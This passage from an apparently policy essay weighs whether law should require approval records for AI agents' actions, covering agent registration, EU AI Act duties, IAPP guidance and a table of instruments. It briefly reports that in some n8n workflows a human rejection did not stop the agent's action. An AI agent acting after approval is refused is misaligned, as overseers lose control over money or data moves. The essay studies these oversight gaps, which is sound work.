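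The system also wouldn't settle a dispute about Dana's approval. For a company, the registration authority checks only the company, so the trace would end at her employer. The proof shows that a registered agent made the call, not that anyone approved it. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection also share its key, so if the accounts-payable agent and the checking agent ran this way, the proofs wouldn't show which one had acted. A fraudster can also pay someone else to register an agent, and the trace would then lead to that person instead of the fraudster.

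No law requires AI agents to register, although services can refuse those that don't. *Law at the Speed of AI* finds that no digital identity framework in force covers AI agents. This may be because registration is voluntary, or because the system hadn't launched on schedule.

### Should the law require records?

He and colleagues make the strongest argument in favour. Monitoring agents, giving them public reputations and blocking harmful actions can all reduce harm, but someone who has already lost money needs a specific person or company to sue. Without records that connect an action to an agent, and the agent to its principal, there may be no defendant. The argument is persuasive for fraud involving more than one company, but weaker where the law can compensate victims in another way, for instance by making a payment service refund unauthorized transfers regardless of who caused them.

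Surapani and colleagues argue that people who delegate to an agent should be able to see what it did with their authority, intervene while it is working and contest the result. Dana can't count on any of this if her employer decides whether to keep a record. A voluntary system can also reward companies for keeping poor logs, because they have less to disclose when something goes wrong.

Cost is a common objection, and the EU gave it as a reason for its postponement. But the 2026 regulation attributes the heavier burden to delays in setting standards and establishing national authorities, not to storage. Storing a few short records for each invoice costs almost nothing. Firms spend more on deciding whether a rule applies, connecting old systems and answering requests for evidence, and these expenses fall hardest on small firms.

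The surveillance objection is more serious. In China's system, every participating service holds a history of each agent's calls, and the State Information Center can link all the agents that belong to one person, though it doesn't know the person's name. An employer could similarly use approval logs to rank staff by how fast they click. A law could restrict who may use the records and for what purpose, but the restrictions would work only if enforced.

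Companies can also keep the required records without controlling what their agents do. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy association IAPP, warns that companies present an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. IAPP wants to see a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, a route for escalation and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even this evidence wouldn't show that a refusal blocks the action, and in some of the n8n workflows it didn't. A regulator could ask companies to run Deng and colleagues' paired test of approval and rejection, which would cost little and reveal more than additional paperwork.

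A narrow duty would meet many of these objections. It could require a short approval record only when an agent's action moves money, discloses personal data or can't be undone. The table shows how far existing laws and standards are from requiring this. "Implied" means a company would find it hard to follow the rule, or to prove its case, without the information.

| Instrument and status | Approver | Scope | Expiry | Retries | Delegation |
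|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems; from December 2027 | Implied | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification; from December 2027 | Required | Implied | Not mentioned | Implied | Not mentioned |
| California SB 53, in force; New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
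| UETA; in force in nearly all US states | Implied | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Implied | Not mentioned |
| NIST work on agent identity; early stage | No rules yet | No rules yet | No rules yet | No rules yet | No rules yet |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework; voluntary | Implied | Implied | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Implied |
| ISO/IEC 42001; voluntary | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation |
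| China's agent-identity system; voluntary, launch planned for 2026 | Not mentioned; identifies only the agent's principal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Implied, because each call leaves a proof | Implied, but sub-agents can look identical |
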